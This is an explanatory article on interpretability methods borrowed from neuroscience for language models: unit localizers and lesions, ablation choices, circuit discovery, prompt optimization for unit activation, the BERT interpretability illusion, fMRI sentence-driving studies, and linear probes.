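The researchers also used the units to predict fMRI responses to sentences. Very small sets of selected units predicted the responses better than random ones, but at 0.5% and 1% of the model there was no significant difference in either of two datasets. The evidence that the selected units resemble the brain is therefore weakest for the full 1% that the researchers later removed.

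### What happens when the language units are gone

For the lesions, AlKhamissi and colleagues set the selected units to zero in ten models, from GPT-2 Large to Llama 2 13B. As a control, they removed the same number of units at random from the rest of the model, using three different draws. They tested the models on two collections of grammar tests, SyntaxGym and BLiMP, and on GLUE, a broader set of language tasks. Averaging the published scores over all ten models gives:

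| Share of units removed | Score after removing language units | Score after removing random units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| 0.125% | 61.0 | 73.1 |
| 1% | 44.8 | 70.9 |

BLiMP consists of minimal pairs, so guessing would score 50%. After losing 1% of their units, six of the ten models scored between 49% and 56%. The damage also showed in their completions. Given "The quick brown fox", an intact Mistral 7B continued with "jumps over the lazy dog", and it still did so after losing a random 1% of its units. Without its language units, it produced "foxfool" and then kept repeating "fool".

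These units clearly matter more than the average unit, but that doesn't show they are specialised for language, because a model that writes gibberish will fail any test that uses words. People with aphasia can show that they still understand arithmetic or social situations through numerals, pictures or gestures. A text-only model has no such alternative, and AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate language from other abilities as neuroscientists can.

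### Reasoning and theory of mind

The same team tried two other localizers from neuroscience. Human brains have a "multiple demand" network, which becomes more active as tasks of many kinds get harder. To find a counterpart in models, the researchers compared 100 hard sums, using numbers between 100 and 200, with 100 easy ones. For theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, they compared ten stories about a person with a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph, map or other record, which also involve information that is no longer true but don't involve a mind.

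They then removed the top 1% of units from ten instruction-tuned models. The tests were multiple-choice mathematics problems and short stories in which someone moves an object, sometimes while another character is away. The averages over the ten models were:

| Test | Intact model | Selected units removed | Random units removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 37.5 | 34.3 | 35.7 |
| Theory of mind | 64.9 | 60.0 | 60.1 |

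On average, the theory-of-mind units were no more important than random ones. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked at the models individually and reported specialised units for reasoning in three of them and for theory of mind in four. Some of these cases are doubtful. Llama 2 13B, one of the three, scored 29.4% on mathematics before the lesion and 25.5% after it. Guessing among four answers gives 25%, so the model had little ability to lose.

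Scores can also fall without the loss of a specific ability. Phi-3.5 Mini's accuracy on false-belief questions dropped from 51% to 18% after the theory-of-mind lesion, but removing random units gave the same 18%. Both lesions also raised its accuracy on true-belief questions from 86% to at least 97%. The damaged model may have tended to answer with the object's current location, whatever the character knew.

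The small number of stories is probably part of the problem. With ten stimuli per condition instead of 240, the example unit's t-value would fall from 5.5 to about 1.1. Among units with no real preference, 1% would exceed 2.5 by chance, so the example unit would probably not be selected. Ten stories can be enough for a human brain, where each measurement averages over many thousands of neurons and researchers know roughly where to look.

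Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested the two localizers more thoroughly, on 11 language models and five models that also accept images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. Two of the four researchers had also worked on the original study. They compared removing the top 1% of units with removing the least active 1% and with removing 15 random sets of units. Removing the top units did not do significantly more damage than both controls on any of the six benchmarks. On one set of mathematics problems, removing the least active units did significantly more damage than removing the top ones.

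Jamaa and colleagues also swapped the localizers, testing the models on theory-of-mind questions after removing the mathematics units. If the method worked, removing the theory-of-mind units should have hurt performance on these questions more. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, removing the mathematics units caused the larger drop in performance. The models had to write out their answers, so some of the errors may come from trouble following the answer format. That could add noise to the comparison, but the results still don't support the claim that the localizers find different, task-specific parts.

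A larger and more varied set of stimuli may help. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) describes four theory-of-mind localizers covering false beliefs, the intentions behind what people say, economic games and moral judgments. GPT-5 generated 100 stimuli for each condition, modelled on materials that had worked in brain-imaging studies. With that many stimuli, the example unit would have a t-value of 3.5, well above most chance results.

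Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether models use the same mechanisms for theory of mind as for pragmatics, which means working out what a speaker implies. Across 48 models, accuracy on the two kinds of task had a correlation of 0.68. Theory-of-mind scores also predicted pragmatics scores better than scores on two general language benchmarks did. But better models tend to be better at most things, and the 48 models came from only seven families, so the correlation alone is weak evidence for shared parts. The researchers also report causal evidence for theory-of-mind units from their localizer experiments, which the earlier study had not clearly found. They describe the overall evidence for shared mechanisms as "suggestive". The causal evidence suggests that the ten-story localizer was at fault for at least some of the earlier failures, but it doesn't explain why mathematics units matter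 so much for stories about beliefs.

### What does it mean to switch off a unit?

All the lesions so far worked by setting units to zero. This is called zero ablation, and it is the most obvious choice, but zero isn't necessarily a neutral value for a unit. Suppose a unit has an activation of 21 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 19 when it is singular, and that the two occur equally often. For a sentence with a plural subject, a researcher could replace the 21 in three ways:

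| Method | Replacement value | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero ablation | 0 | Removes the information about number and also the large constant |
| Mean ablation | 20 | Removes the information about number and keeps the constant |
| Activation patching | 19, copied from the matching singular sentence | Replaces "plural" with "singular" |

During training, later layers always received a value near 20 from this unit, so they may fail when they receive 0, even if the task doesn't require information about number. Models also rescale the whole hidden state before each layer processes it, so removing a very large value changes the relative size of all the others. Mean ablation is less disruptive, but it can still create a state that never occurs naturally, since the unit in this example is never at exactly 20.

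Activation patching avoids most of this problem because the replacement comes from a real run of the model, but it can only find parts that respond differently to the two inputs. With the inputs "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet", it can find the parts that carry the difference in number. It will miss parts that do the same thing for both, such as predicting that a verb should come next. The choice of the second input therefore determines what the experiment can find, as the choice of control stimuli does for a localizer.

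### Did the lesions just remove outliers?

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) argue that zero ablation could explain the dramatic language results. Some units in language models have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and merely storing these outlier values less precisely can ruin a model's performance. Hanna and colleagues suggest that a method based on differences in activation is likely to select these units because their values are so large. The damage would then come from zeroing the outliers, whether or not the model has a language network.

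The selection part of this argument needs qualifying. AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by t rather than by the raw difference, so large values alone won't put a unit in the top 1%. If a unit's activations are all 20 times larger, the difference and the standard deviation are too, and t stays the same. But an outlier that also responds a little more reliably to sentences will be included, and setting it to zero could do far more harm than removing an ordinary unit.

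Some lesion results suggest that a few units have a very large effect. In Gemma 2B, removing 46 language units lowered the average score from 69.7 to 45.4, while removing another 322 lowered it only to 38.2. Removing a random 0.5% of Gemma's units had almost no effect, but removing a random 1% lowered the score by more than nine points, possibly because one of the larger random sets happened to include a few crucial units. Neither result shows that the crucial units are outliers, and Hanna and colleagues did not check the localized units directly.

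Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) later applied the t-test method to grammar in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, using seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. They compared grammatical and ungrammatical versions of the same sentence, separately for each of the 67 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, which has 1,000 minimal pairs per phenomenon. This is a better test than comparing sentences against invented words, because the two versions are much more closely matched and consist almost entirely of the same familiar words.

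They split the pairs for each phenomenon in half and localized the units separately in each half. The two sets shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon, compared with 1% expected by chance. They repeated this with only grammatical sentences, randomly labelling half of them "ungrammatical". If the method selected units just for having large or variable activations, the two sets should again have shared many units. The overlap was 1.03%, essentially chance.

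To test whether the units mattered, the researchers localized them on half of the pairs and removed them while the model judged the other half. This lowered accuracy by an average of 7.61 percentage points across all 67 phenomena and seven models, compared with 1.68 for removing random units. Mean ablation, which keeps each unit at its usual value, also lowered accuracy more for the localized units than for random ones, and outliers can't easily account for that result.

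So the objection doesn't rule out localizers in general, but it still applies to the original language lesions. The random-label test shows that units aren't selected for having large values, but the selected sets could still contain outliers. The effect on grammar was also far smaller and less consistent than the collapse in the earlier study. Average drops ranged from 0.76 points for DeepSeek's model to 20.91 for Gemma 3, and leaving out Gemma lowers the overall average from 7.61 to 5.4. Phenomena with more consistent units didn't show larger drops. A unit can respond reliably to a grammatical error without contributing much to the model's judgment.

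### From necessary parts to whole circuits

If a clean ablation destroys an ability, it shows only that the removed part is necessary under those conditions. The part may do a small share of the computation. Removing a radio's power supply stops the music, but the power supply doesn't select the station. To show that a set of parts is sufficient, researchers have to disable everything else and check that the model can still do the task.

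Hanna and colleagues looked for parts that meet both requirements. A circuit, in their sense, is a small set of connections between a model's attention heads and feed-forward parts that reproduces its behaviour on one task. They run the model on an input such as "The keys on the cabinet", but every connection outside the circuit carries the signal from "The key on the cabinet" instead. If the circuit is complete, the model will still prefer "are". They measure this with a score called faithfulness:

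F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

For agreement, m is the intact model's probability for plural verbs minus its probability for singular ones. m_∅ is the same difference when every connection carries the signal from the singular sentence, and m_C is the difference when only the circuit carries the signal from the plural sentence. If m = 0.60, m_∅ = −0.50 and m_C = 0.45, then F = 0.95 / 1.10 = 0.86, so the circuit recovers 86% of the effect. F can exceed 1 because the circuit may leave out connections that work against the right answer.

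Testing every connection directly would require a separate run for each one, so Hanna and colleagues estimated the effects instead. They multiplied how much the signal on a connection differs between the two inputs by how strongly the score for the answer responds to small changes in that signal. If a signal changes from 21 to 19 and each unit of increase would raise the score by 0.03, the estimated effect is −0.06. The response can vary between 21 and 19, so they measured it at several points in that range. For each task, they then took the connections with the largest estimated effects, adding more until the circuit reached 85% faithfulness.

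### Does language have its own circuits?

Hanna and colleagues used this method to look for something like the brain's separation between language and other kinds of thought. Some neuroscientists question whether the brain separates the two so cleanly, and Hanna and colleagues take no position on that. Formal competence means getting the form of language right, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Functional competence means using language to do something that also requires knowledge or reasoning, such as naming a country's capital. They studied five base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, using five formal and five functional tasks.

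| Formal tasks | Functional tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Subject–verb agreement | Naming the person who receives a gift |
| Matching "he" or "she" to an earlier noun | Remembering which object is in which box |
| Choosing between "never" and "ever" | Remembering the colour of an object |
| Naming a category ("Roses are a type of...") | Giving an end year later than the start year |
| Forming the plural or singular of an invented noun | Naming a country's capital |

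They compared the circuits in two ways. The simpler measure is overlap, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If one circuit has 100 connections, another has 400, and they share 50, the overlap is 50/450 = 0.11. The other measure, cross-task faithfulness, is how well the circuit for one task performs another task when the rest of the model is disabled.

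| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on which circuit does which task |

Measured by overlap, the circuits do not form a single language network, because those for two formal tasks share hardly more connections than those for a formal and a functional task. An overlap of 0.11 is still well above chance, since two random circuits with 2% of the connections each would overlap by about 0.01. Many of the connections common to all the circuits run through the feed-forward parts, all of which appear in every circuit. The functional tasks' use of English does not fully explain the overlap, since two tasks without any sentences (arithmetic in symbols and copying a random token) also overlapped with the formal tasks, by 0.09 on average.

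Cross-task faithfulness does separate the two groups. When the researchers clustered the tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks ended up together. The separation was even clearer when they built circuits from whole components or individual units instead of connections. The two measures can disagree because overlap counts every shared connection equally, while cross-task faithfulness depends mostly on the important ones. Two circuits that share only a tenth of their connections might still share the most important ones.

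This is evidence of a division between formal and functional language, but the division is weak in absolute terms. A typical formal circuit recovers only about a ninth (0.11) of a model's performance on another formal task, much less than a single grammar module would recover.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about grammar. No unit in any model was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena, and the most general unit, in Gemma 3, was in the top 1% for 52. The main exception was agreement, which they tested between subjects and verbs, between words such as "these" and their nouns, and between pronouns such as "herself" and the nouns they refer to. Units for one type of agreement overlapped with units for another by 15–23%, but with units for other kinds of grammar by only 6–8%. Agreement units also overlapped more between languages with similar grammar, which fits the earlier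 finding that models use similar attention heads for agreement in different languages.

However, some of these units may respond to odd sentences in general. The researchers also replaced nouns or verbs to make sentences less sensible but still grammatical, and the units identified this way overlapped with the agreement units by 13%. That is more than the overlap between agreement and the rest of grammar, and not far below the overlap between different types of agreement. The researchers also did not remove the units for one type of agreement and test another type, which would show whether both types depend on the units they share.

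### Double dissociation

Testing an ability that a lesion should leave intact is as important as testing one that it should damage. Suppose a lesion lowers a model's grammar score from 80% to 60% and leaves its arithmetic score at 70%. The lesion may have hit a part that specialises in grammar, or it may have caused mild general damage that the grammar test is better at detecting than the arithmetic test.

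A second lesion that lowers arithmetic performance but spares grammar would rule out the explanation that grammar is simply more fragile. Neuropsychologists call this opposite pair of effects a double dissociation, and have long used it to argue that two abilities depend on different parts of the brain. The experiment crosses two lesions with two tasks, giving four cells, much like the factorial designs used for prompts.

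By this standard, the evidence from localizers is thin. *The LLM Language Network* reported no task that models could still do after their language units were lesioned. Jamaa and colleagues tested theory of mind after removing either the theory-of-mind units or the mathematics units, and removing the mathematics units did more damage. They reported no test of mathematics after removing the theory-of-mind units. The cross-task results from Hanna and colleagues come closest, because formal circuits were poor at functional tasks and vice versa. But they tested what each circuit could do on its own, not whether a model could manage without it.

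Even a double dissociation doesn't show that a part's job matches the name of the task. Neuroscientists found this with a simulated microprocessor in which some transistors were essential to only one video game.

### Does a similar deficit mean a similar mechanism?

The best-known contrast between language disorders is between Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia. People with Broca's aphasia speak slowly and with effort, often leaving out small grammatical words, but usually understand much of what others say. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently, but what they say makes little sense, and their comprehension is poor. Researchers have begun to look for lesions in language models that reproduce these patterns, and to match the errors of damaged models to those of people who have had strokes.

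Matching errors is a stricter test than matching total scores, since two systems can both score 60% while failing on completely different questions. But as with any inference from behaviour, different causes can produce the same result. A damaged model might leave out "the" and "is" because it has lost a part that builds sentence structure, or because the lesion happened to make very common words less likely. Either way, its output would look like Broca's aphasia. He and colleagues showed with artificial networks that two systems can match in how often they give each answer and still work differently inside.

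Searching through many lesions can also produce a match by chance. A researcher can create thousands of lesions by varying which parts to remove, how many, and how severely to damage them. If each of 1,000 lesions had a 5% chance of resembling a patient's errors by accident, about 50 would do so, so finding one would not be surprising. The match would be more convincing if the researcher chose the lesion using one set of errors and it then predicted the patient's errors on a different task better than lesions of the same size elsewhere in the model.

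Lesions also differ between brains and models. A stroke damages neighbouring tissue supplied by the same blood vessel, including the fibres that pass through it. The units in a model's layer have no such neighbourhoods, and a researcher can remove a scattered 1% of them and leave the rest intact. A deficit that people and models share could still be informative if it showed that two grammatical abilities depend on each other in both, even if the brain and the model carry out those abilities differently.

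### When the rest of the network compensates

Ablation can also miss parts that matter. After a stroke, people often regain some language over the following months as the brain reorganises. A language model can't reorganise like this during an experiment, because its weights don't change. But it can compensate immediately if several parts do the same job, or if later layers rely more on other parts when the signal is missing.

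Suppose two attention heads each add 3 to the score of "are", and the model picks "are" if they add at least 2 in total. Removing either head leaves 3, so the answer doesn't change. Removing both leaves 0, and the model gets it wrong. Each head is sufficient for the right answer, so neither is necessary, and a researcher who removed them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither was involved.

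Measuring probabilities instead of correct answers would reveal part of the effect here, since the score still falls from 6 to 3 when one head is missing. But it wouldn't help if a later part fully compensated for the missing head. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because a set of 1,310 units contains 857,395 pairs, even before counting groups of three or more.

Small effects from a lesion are therefore hard to interpret. When AlKhamissi and colleagues removed the top 0.125% of language units from Llama 3.1 8B, its average score fell by only 1.6 points, compared with 21 points when they removed the top 1%. The remaining language units may have compensated for the 163 that were removed, or the t-test may have ranked less important units first. The 0.76-point drop in DeepSeek's grammar is ambiguous in the same way. Running only the selected units, with everything else patched,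 would help distinguish these explanations. If those units could do the task by themselves, a small drop after removing them would suggest that other parts of the network can do it too.

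## Which prompts drive a given unit most strongly?

Researchers use a localizer to look for the units behind a chosen ability. Neuroscientists also work in the opposite direction. They pick a cell, present many stimuli, and look for the one that makes the cell fire most, called its preferred stimulus. Many cells in the visual cortex, for example, fire most for an edge at a particular angle. Researchers can do the same with a unit in a language model, either by ranking existing texts by how strongly they activate it or by constructing a prompt that activates it as strongly as possible.

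A researcher runs the model on a large collection of texts, records the unit's activation, and reads the passages with the highest values. This takes a lot of compute to study one unit, but little per unit to study thousands, because one pass through the collection covers every unit. The method also can't find an input that isn't in the collection.

### Constructing a prompt

For an image model, a researcher can start from random pixels and repeatedly adjust each one in whichever direction raises the unit's activation. Text doesn't allow such small adjustments, because there is no token halfway between "dog" and "cat". Some earlier researchers adjusted the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, then replaced each list with the closest one belonging to a real token, but this replacement could leave the activation low.

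Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, searched among real tokens instead. They also had to deal with a second problem, which is that a prompt chosen only for its activation will be gibberish. Their method therefore scores each prompt as

score = activation − λ × average surprisal per token,

with surprisal in natural logarithms. The number λ sets how much readability counts. These are two of the prompts they found for a unit in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, an open base model:

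| Prompt | Activation | Average surprisal | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" | 7.34 | 3.48 | 6.99 | 3.86 |
| "following column: Thedate*KKril%). example," | 10.16 | 8.16 | 9.34 | 2.00 |

The best value of λ differs from unit to unit, so the algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), uses eight values at once:

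1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens.
2. For each position in each prompt, estimate how the score would change if any other token in the vocabulary were there, and list the 512 most promising replacements.
3. Make 32 copies of each prompt, replacing one token in each copy with a token from the list for that position.
4. Run the model on all 256 copies and keep the best one for each value of λ.
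5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for 300 rounds in total. Every 30 rounds, discard all the prompts except one and continue from there.

Step 2 estimates the change in the score by multiplying a difference by the score's slope (the gradient), the same shortcut Hanna and colleagues used in their search for circuits. If x is the current token's list of numbers, x′ is the replacement's and g is the gradient, the estimated change is (x′ − x) · g. The slope can change between the two tokens, so step 4 runs the model on real prompts. The whole search took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor.

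The layer 10 unit responded to phrases that introduce examples, including "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple". It also responded strongly to odd combinations such as "for EX'd example", which produced an activation of 8.85. This suggests that the unit responds to several phrases, and more strongly when a prompt contains more than one. Ranking ordinary text would probably never have provided this evidence. Constructed prompts about as predictable as normal text reached activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the highest-activating passages from 500 million tokens.

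The search is unreliable, though. In 60 runs on this unit from different random starts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. A run can get stuck when no single-token replacement improves the prompt, even if changing two tokens together would. Thompson and colleagues also found that scanning 100 million tokens of text did slightly better than constructing prompts when they targeted random directions in the hidden states and allowed only reasonably predictable prompts.

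Later methods try to avoid getting stuck. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) searches for prompts that activate features from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few active features from a very large set. The method builds its first prompts from single tokens by adding words to which the model assigns high probability, then swaps tokens much as EPO does. It keeps several groups of prompts that don't compete with each other, so one early success can't dominate the search. In the paper's tests on Gemma 2 2B, it consistently found prompts that activated the features more strongly than those found by EPO and two other methods. The paper also describes two extensions of EPO from *ContextBench* (2025). One uses another language model to generate variations on the current prompts, and the other keeps the tokens that activate the feature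 most and uses a second model to rewrite the text around them.

### An illusion in BERT

A unit's strongest examples often have an obvious theme, which can be misleading. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) ranked sentences by how strongly they activated unit 221 in BERT's last layer. The top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from novels were about characters taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who had used only one of these collections would have seen a clear pattern and drawn the wrong conclusion about what the unit does.

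Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences from four collections without knowing whether each set was a unit's top ten, the sentences that drove it most strongly, or a random sample. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top tens and 14% of the random samples. But they also found one in 82% of the top tens for random directions, which mix all the units in arbitrary proportions. A clear pattern is therefore poor evidence that a unit has a special job. On average, each unit had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

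Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how BERT's hidden states are arranged. Sentences with similar meanings have similar hidden states, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours that share a topic. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space of hidden states, so the furthest sentences in one collection have little to do with those in another. The annotators contributed too, since some saw patterns far more readily than others.

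Some directions had a consistent meaning. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by a unit's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Within a single collection of sentences, 23–30% of the pairs of units and words showed this pattern, compared with 1.7% by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four collections, but that would almost never happen by chance.

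The study used a single model from 2018 and one hidden state per sentence, so the numbers may differ for current models. Its recommendation to test every interpretation on several collections applies to any model. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) partly followed this advice by checking that each set of top prompts came from at least two sources.

### Testing a description

Even with varied text, the strongest prompts may not be typical of what activates a unit. Activations above 5 in the Pythia unit come mainly from example phrases, but many unrelated prompts produce activations up to 5. A description based on the ten strongest prompts would miss all of these. Constructed prompts are especially likely to be atypical because they come from a search for extreme activations.

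The usual remedy is to sample the whole range of activation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a language model up to ten of a feature's strongest examples, plus five from each quarter of its nonzero activations, and has it write a description. A second model then predicts from the description alone which passages from other articles activate the feature. The test includes difficult cases in which the feature is inactive but a similar one is active. Using several collections still matters, since examples from across the range could all come from the same narrow kind of text.

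A researcher can also test a description of a feature by writing new prompts. *SAEExplainer* (2026) has a language model write varied sentences that should strongly activate the feature, which exposes descriptions that are too broad. If a feature responds only to questions about songs and the description is "music", many of the new sentences won't activate it. But a description that is too narrow, such as "questions about Eric Clapton songs", would pass. To catch that mistake, the researcher needs prompts just outside the description, such as a question about a Johnny Cash song. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) has a model write positive, negative, borderline and adversarial prompts, compare its predictions with the real activations, and revise the description after failures.

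### Driving and suppressing the human language network

Neuroscientists have used the same cycle of prediction and testing on people, with a language model supplying the predictions. Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, first recorded fMRI responses from five people reading 1,000 varied six-word sentences. They averaged each response over the language areas of the left hemisphere, then fitted an encoding model, a formula that predicts the response from a language model's hidden state:

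predicted response = b + Σ wᵢhᵢ

Here hᵢ is the i-th number in the hidden state of the sentence's last token in layer 22 of GPT2-XL, and the weights wᵢ and the constant b come from a regression that penalises large weights. The predictions correlated with the measured responses at 0.38 on sentences left out of the fitting. Even a perfect model would reach only about 0.56 because of noise in the measurements.

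The researchers then ran about 1.8 million sentences through the encoding model and selected the 250 with the highest predicted responses ("drive" sentences) and the 250 with the lowest ("suppress" sentences). The drive sentences were odd, like "Turin loves me not, nor will," while the suppress sentences were ordinary, like "We were sitting on the couch." Three new participants read both kinds, mixed in with the original 1,000.

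| Experiment | Drive compared with original sentences | Suppress compared with original sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three people, sentences mixed | 85.7% higher | 97.5% lower |
| Four more people, sentences grouped by kind | 12.9% higher | 56.6% lower |

The effect went in the same direction in both experiments, but its size depended on the design, so 85.7% is not a general measure of control. In the mixed experiment, the drive sentences raised the response by 0.27 standard deviations and the suppress sentences lowered it by 0.29.

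Tuckute and colleagues also used gradients to turn random sentences into new ones, as a counterpart to constructed prompts. In two participants, the sentences meant to raise the response raised it by 57%, but those meant to lower it did not. The new sentences often looked like lists of words, a kind of input the encoding model had never been fitted to.

The original correlation of 0.38 could have depended on the particular sentences and people sampled, and it did not show whether the predictions would hold for unusual sentences. The follow-up tested advance predictions on new sentences and new people. Because the researchers chose the sentences and presented them in random order, they could also conclude that the choice of sentence caused the difference in response.

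They could not tell which property of the sentences was responsible, because the drive and suppress sentences differed in many ways at once. To investigate, they calculated the surprisal of 2,000 sentences and had people rate them on ten other properties, such as grammaticality and how easy they were to picture. Surprisal and grammatical form were among the main predictors of the response, but this part of the study is again correlational.

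### Testing an explanation in the scanner

Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, tested explanations of what drives individual voxels, the small cubes of tissue that fMRI measures. They started with encoding models fitted to recordings of three people who had each listened to 20 hours of stories. For each voxel, they found the phrases of one to three words with the highest predicted responses and had a language model summarise them in a short explanation, such as "food preparation". A language model then wrote new stories in which each paragraph focused on one voxel's explanation, and the same three people read these stories in the scanner.

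The researchers tested 17 voxels in each of three people and compared each voxel's response to its own paragraph with its response to the others. Of the 51 voxels, 41 responded more strongly to their own paragraph, compared with about half expected by chance. The average increase was 0.198 standard deviations, and the researchers estimated that the maximum possible increase was 0.4 to 0.7 for most voxels. Explanations worked better when encoding models built from two different language models gave similar predictions of which phrases would produce the strongest responses. Researchers can use this to identify doubtful explanations before paying for a scan.

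The method can also separate properties that normally occur together. Three brain regions respond to places, and in one participant, the stories written for each region activated all three. Antonello and colleagues then wrote stories to activate one region without the other two, for example by including place names but no directions. Place names selectively activated the retrosplenial cortex, and unappetising foods selectively activated the parahippocampal place area. The stories for the occipital place area still activated all three. The method therefore isolated only two of the regions, although Microsoft Research's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments* describes it as having "teased the three apart".

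Researchers searched the prefrontal cortex for new specialised regions, with mixed results. They selected small areas whose explanations were stable, then tested them with new stories. In one person, 47 of 73 areas responded significantly more to the matching stories, but in another only 21 of 128 did. Some areas were in similar places in both people, including ones that responded to dialogue and to clock times.

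A successful test may reveal little about a region's function. Stories about unappetising foods did cause a selective response in the parahippocampal place area, but nobody would conclude that the area exists to detect bad food. A voxel can respond to several unrelated things, and an explanation can be narrower than what the voxel responds to. For one voxel, the explanation was "birthdays", but Antonello and colleagues suspect that the voxel responds to something broader, such as social gatherings. Stories about weddings and about birthdays spent alone could help settle the question.

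## What do decoding, tuning curves and stimulation show?

An encoding model predicts activity from a stimulus. Decoding does the reverse, using the activity to predict a property of the stimulus, such as the latitude of a city named in the prompt. Researchers have used decoding to look for maps of the world inside language models and tuning curves to look for units that respond to numbers. They have also used steering, the counterpart of electrical stimulation, to make models write about a chosen concept. Many claimed parallels with the brain each come from a single model. Wu, Zhao and Chen ran four such experiments on 17 models in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), and several of the results depended on how they took the measurements.

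### Reading a hidden state

A linear probe predicts a property of the stimulus from a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, the same kind of formula that Tuckute and colleagues used to predict brain responses. To test whether a model's hidden states contain the latitudes of 45 cities, a researcher finds the weights that best predict latitude for 36 of them, then uses those weights to predict the latitudes of the other nine. Repeating this with a different nine each time gives a prediction for every city. If the property is a category, such as noun or verb, the probe computes one sum per category and chooses the category with the highest sum.

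Neuroscientists call nearly the same procedure multi-voxel pattern analysis. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) illustrates it with a person in a scanner who looks at stripes at two angles. The researcher selects voxels in the primary visual cortex, trains a linear classifier on some of the trials to tell the angles apart, and tests it on the rest. This would be a linear probe if it used units instead of voxels and prompts instead of trials. *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) treats the two as a single method that started in neuroscience and reached machine learning around 2016.

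Older brain-imaging analyses mostly measured where activity went up or down. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that pattern analysis let researchers study what information the activity contains. Pattern analysis can find information spread across many voxels, even when no single voxel stands out. For example, Ritchie and colleagues describe a study in which Haxby's team could tell when people were looking at faces even after excluding the brain's best-known face area from the analysis.

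Researchers have much better data for language models than for brains. They can read a hidden state exactly, whereas a voxel in a brain scan is a noisy blend of the activity of many thousands of neurons. They can also change a hidden state along the direction a probe has found and see whether the model's answer changes.

### Information that the model doesn't use

A successful probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. Ritchie and colleagues argue that neuroscientists often overlook the same problem. The direction of motion is easier to decode from the primary visual cortex than from a region called MT, even though most cells in MT respond to the direction of motion and fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex do. The likely reason is a bias in how responses vary across the primary visual cortex, which a classifier can exploit whether or not the brain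 does. Decoding alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the primary visual cortex is the more specialized of the two for motion.

A decoder can also perform the computation itself. A powerful enough decoder could recognise objects from the activity of the retina, since all the brain's information about an image comes through it, but nobody thinks the retina recognises objects. Likewise, the first layer of a language model contains the whole prompt. Researchers therefore usually restrict probes to weighted sums, which can only find information that is already in a simple form. Ivanova and colleagues caution that this is only a rough test of what later layers can use, because those layers can do more than compute weighted sums.

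*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested whether networks use the properties that probes can read from them. It compared networks trained on tasks that required a property, such as the tense of a verb, with networks trained on tasks that didn't. Probes read the property about equally well in both cases.

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) found a case where the most accurate probe was useless for changing the model's answer. They gave Llama-2-7B 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and trained probes to read the person's birth year from a hidden state in layer 8. To test a probe's direction, they took prompts about two people, say one born in the 1920s and one in the 1980s. They replaced the first hidden state's value along that direction with the second's and checked whether the predicted decade moved towards the 1980s.

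| Direction | Error in reading the birth year | Error in the decade after the intervention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary regression | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Regression with a penalty on large weights | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Direction trained to change the answer | 0.69 | 6.4 |

Both columns give the average squared error. Always guessing the average birth year would give an error of 1 in the first column. Without any intervention, the error in the second column was also 13.7, so the direction best for reading the birth year had no useful effect on the answer.

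Their explanation starts from how regression sets its weights. If the directions are chosen so that the hidden states' values along them are uncorrelated, the weight on direction i is

wᵢ = covᵢ / (varᵢ + λ/n),

where covᵢ is its covariance with the birth year, varᵢ is its variance, λ is the penalty on large weights, and n is the number of prompts. Suppose one direction has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1, and another barely varies, with a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.25 and 10, so the almost constant direction dominates the probe. With λ/n = 0.01, the weights are about 0.25 and 0.1.

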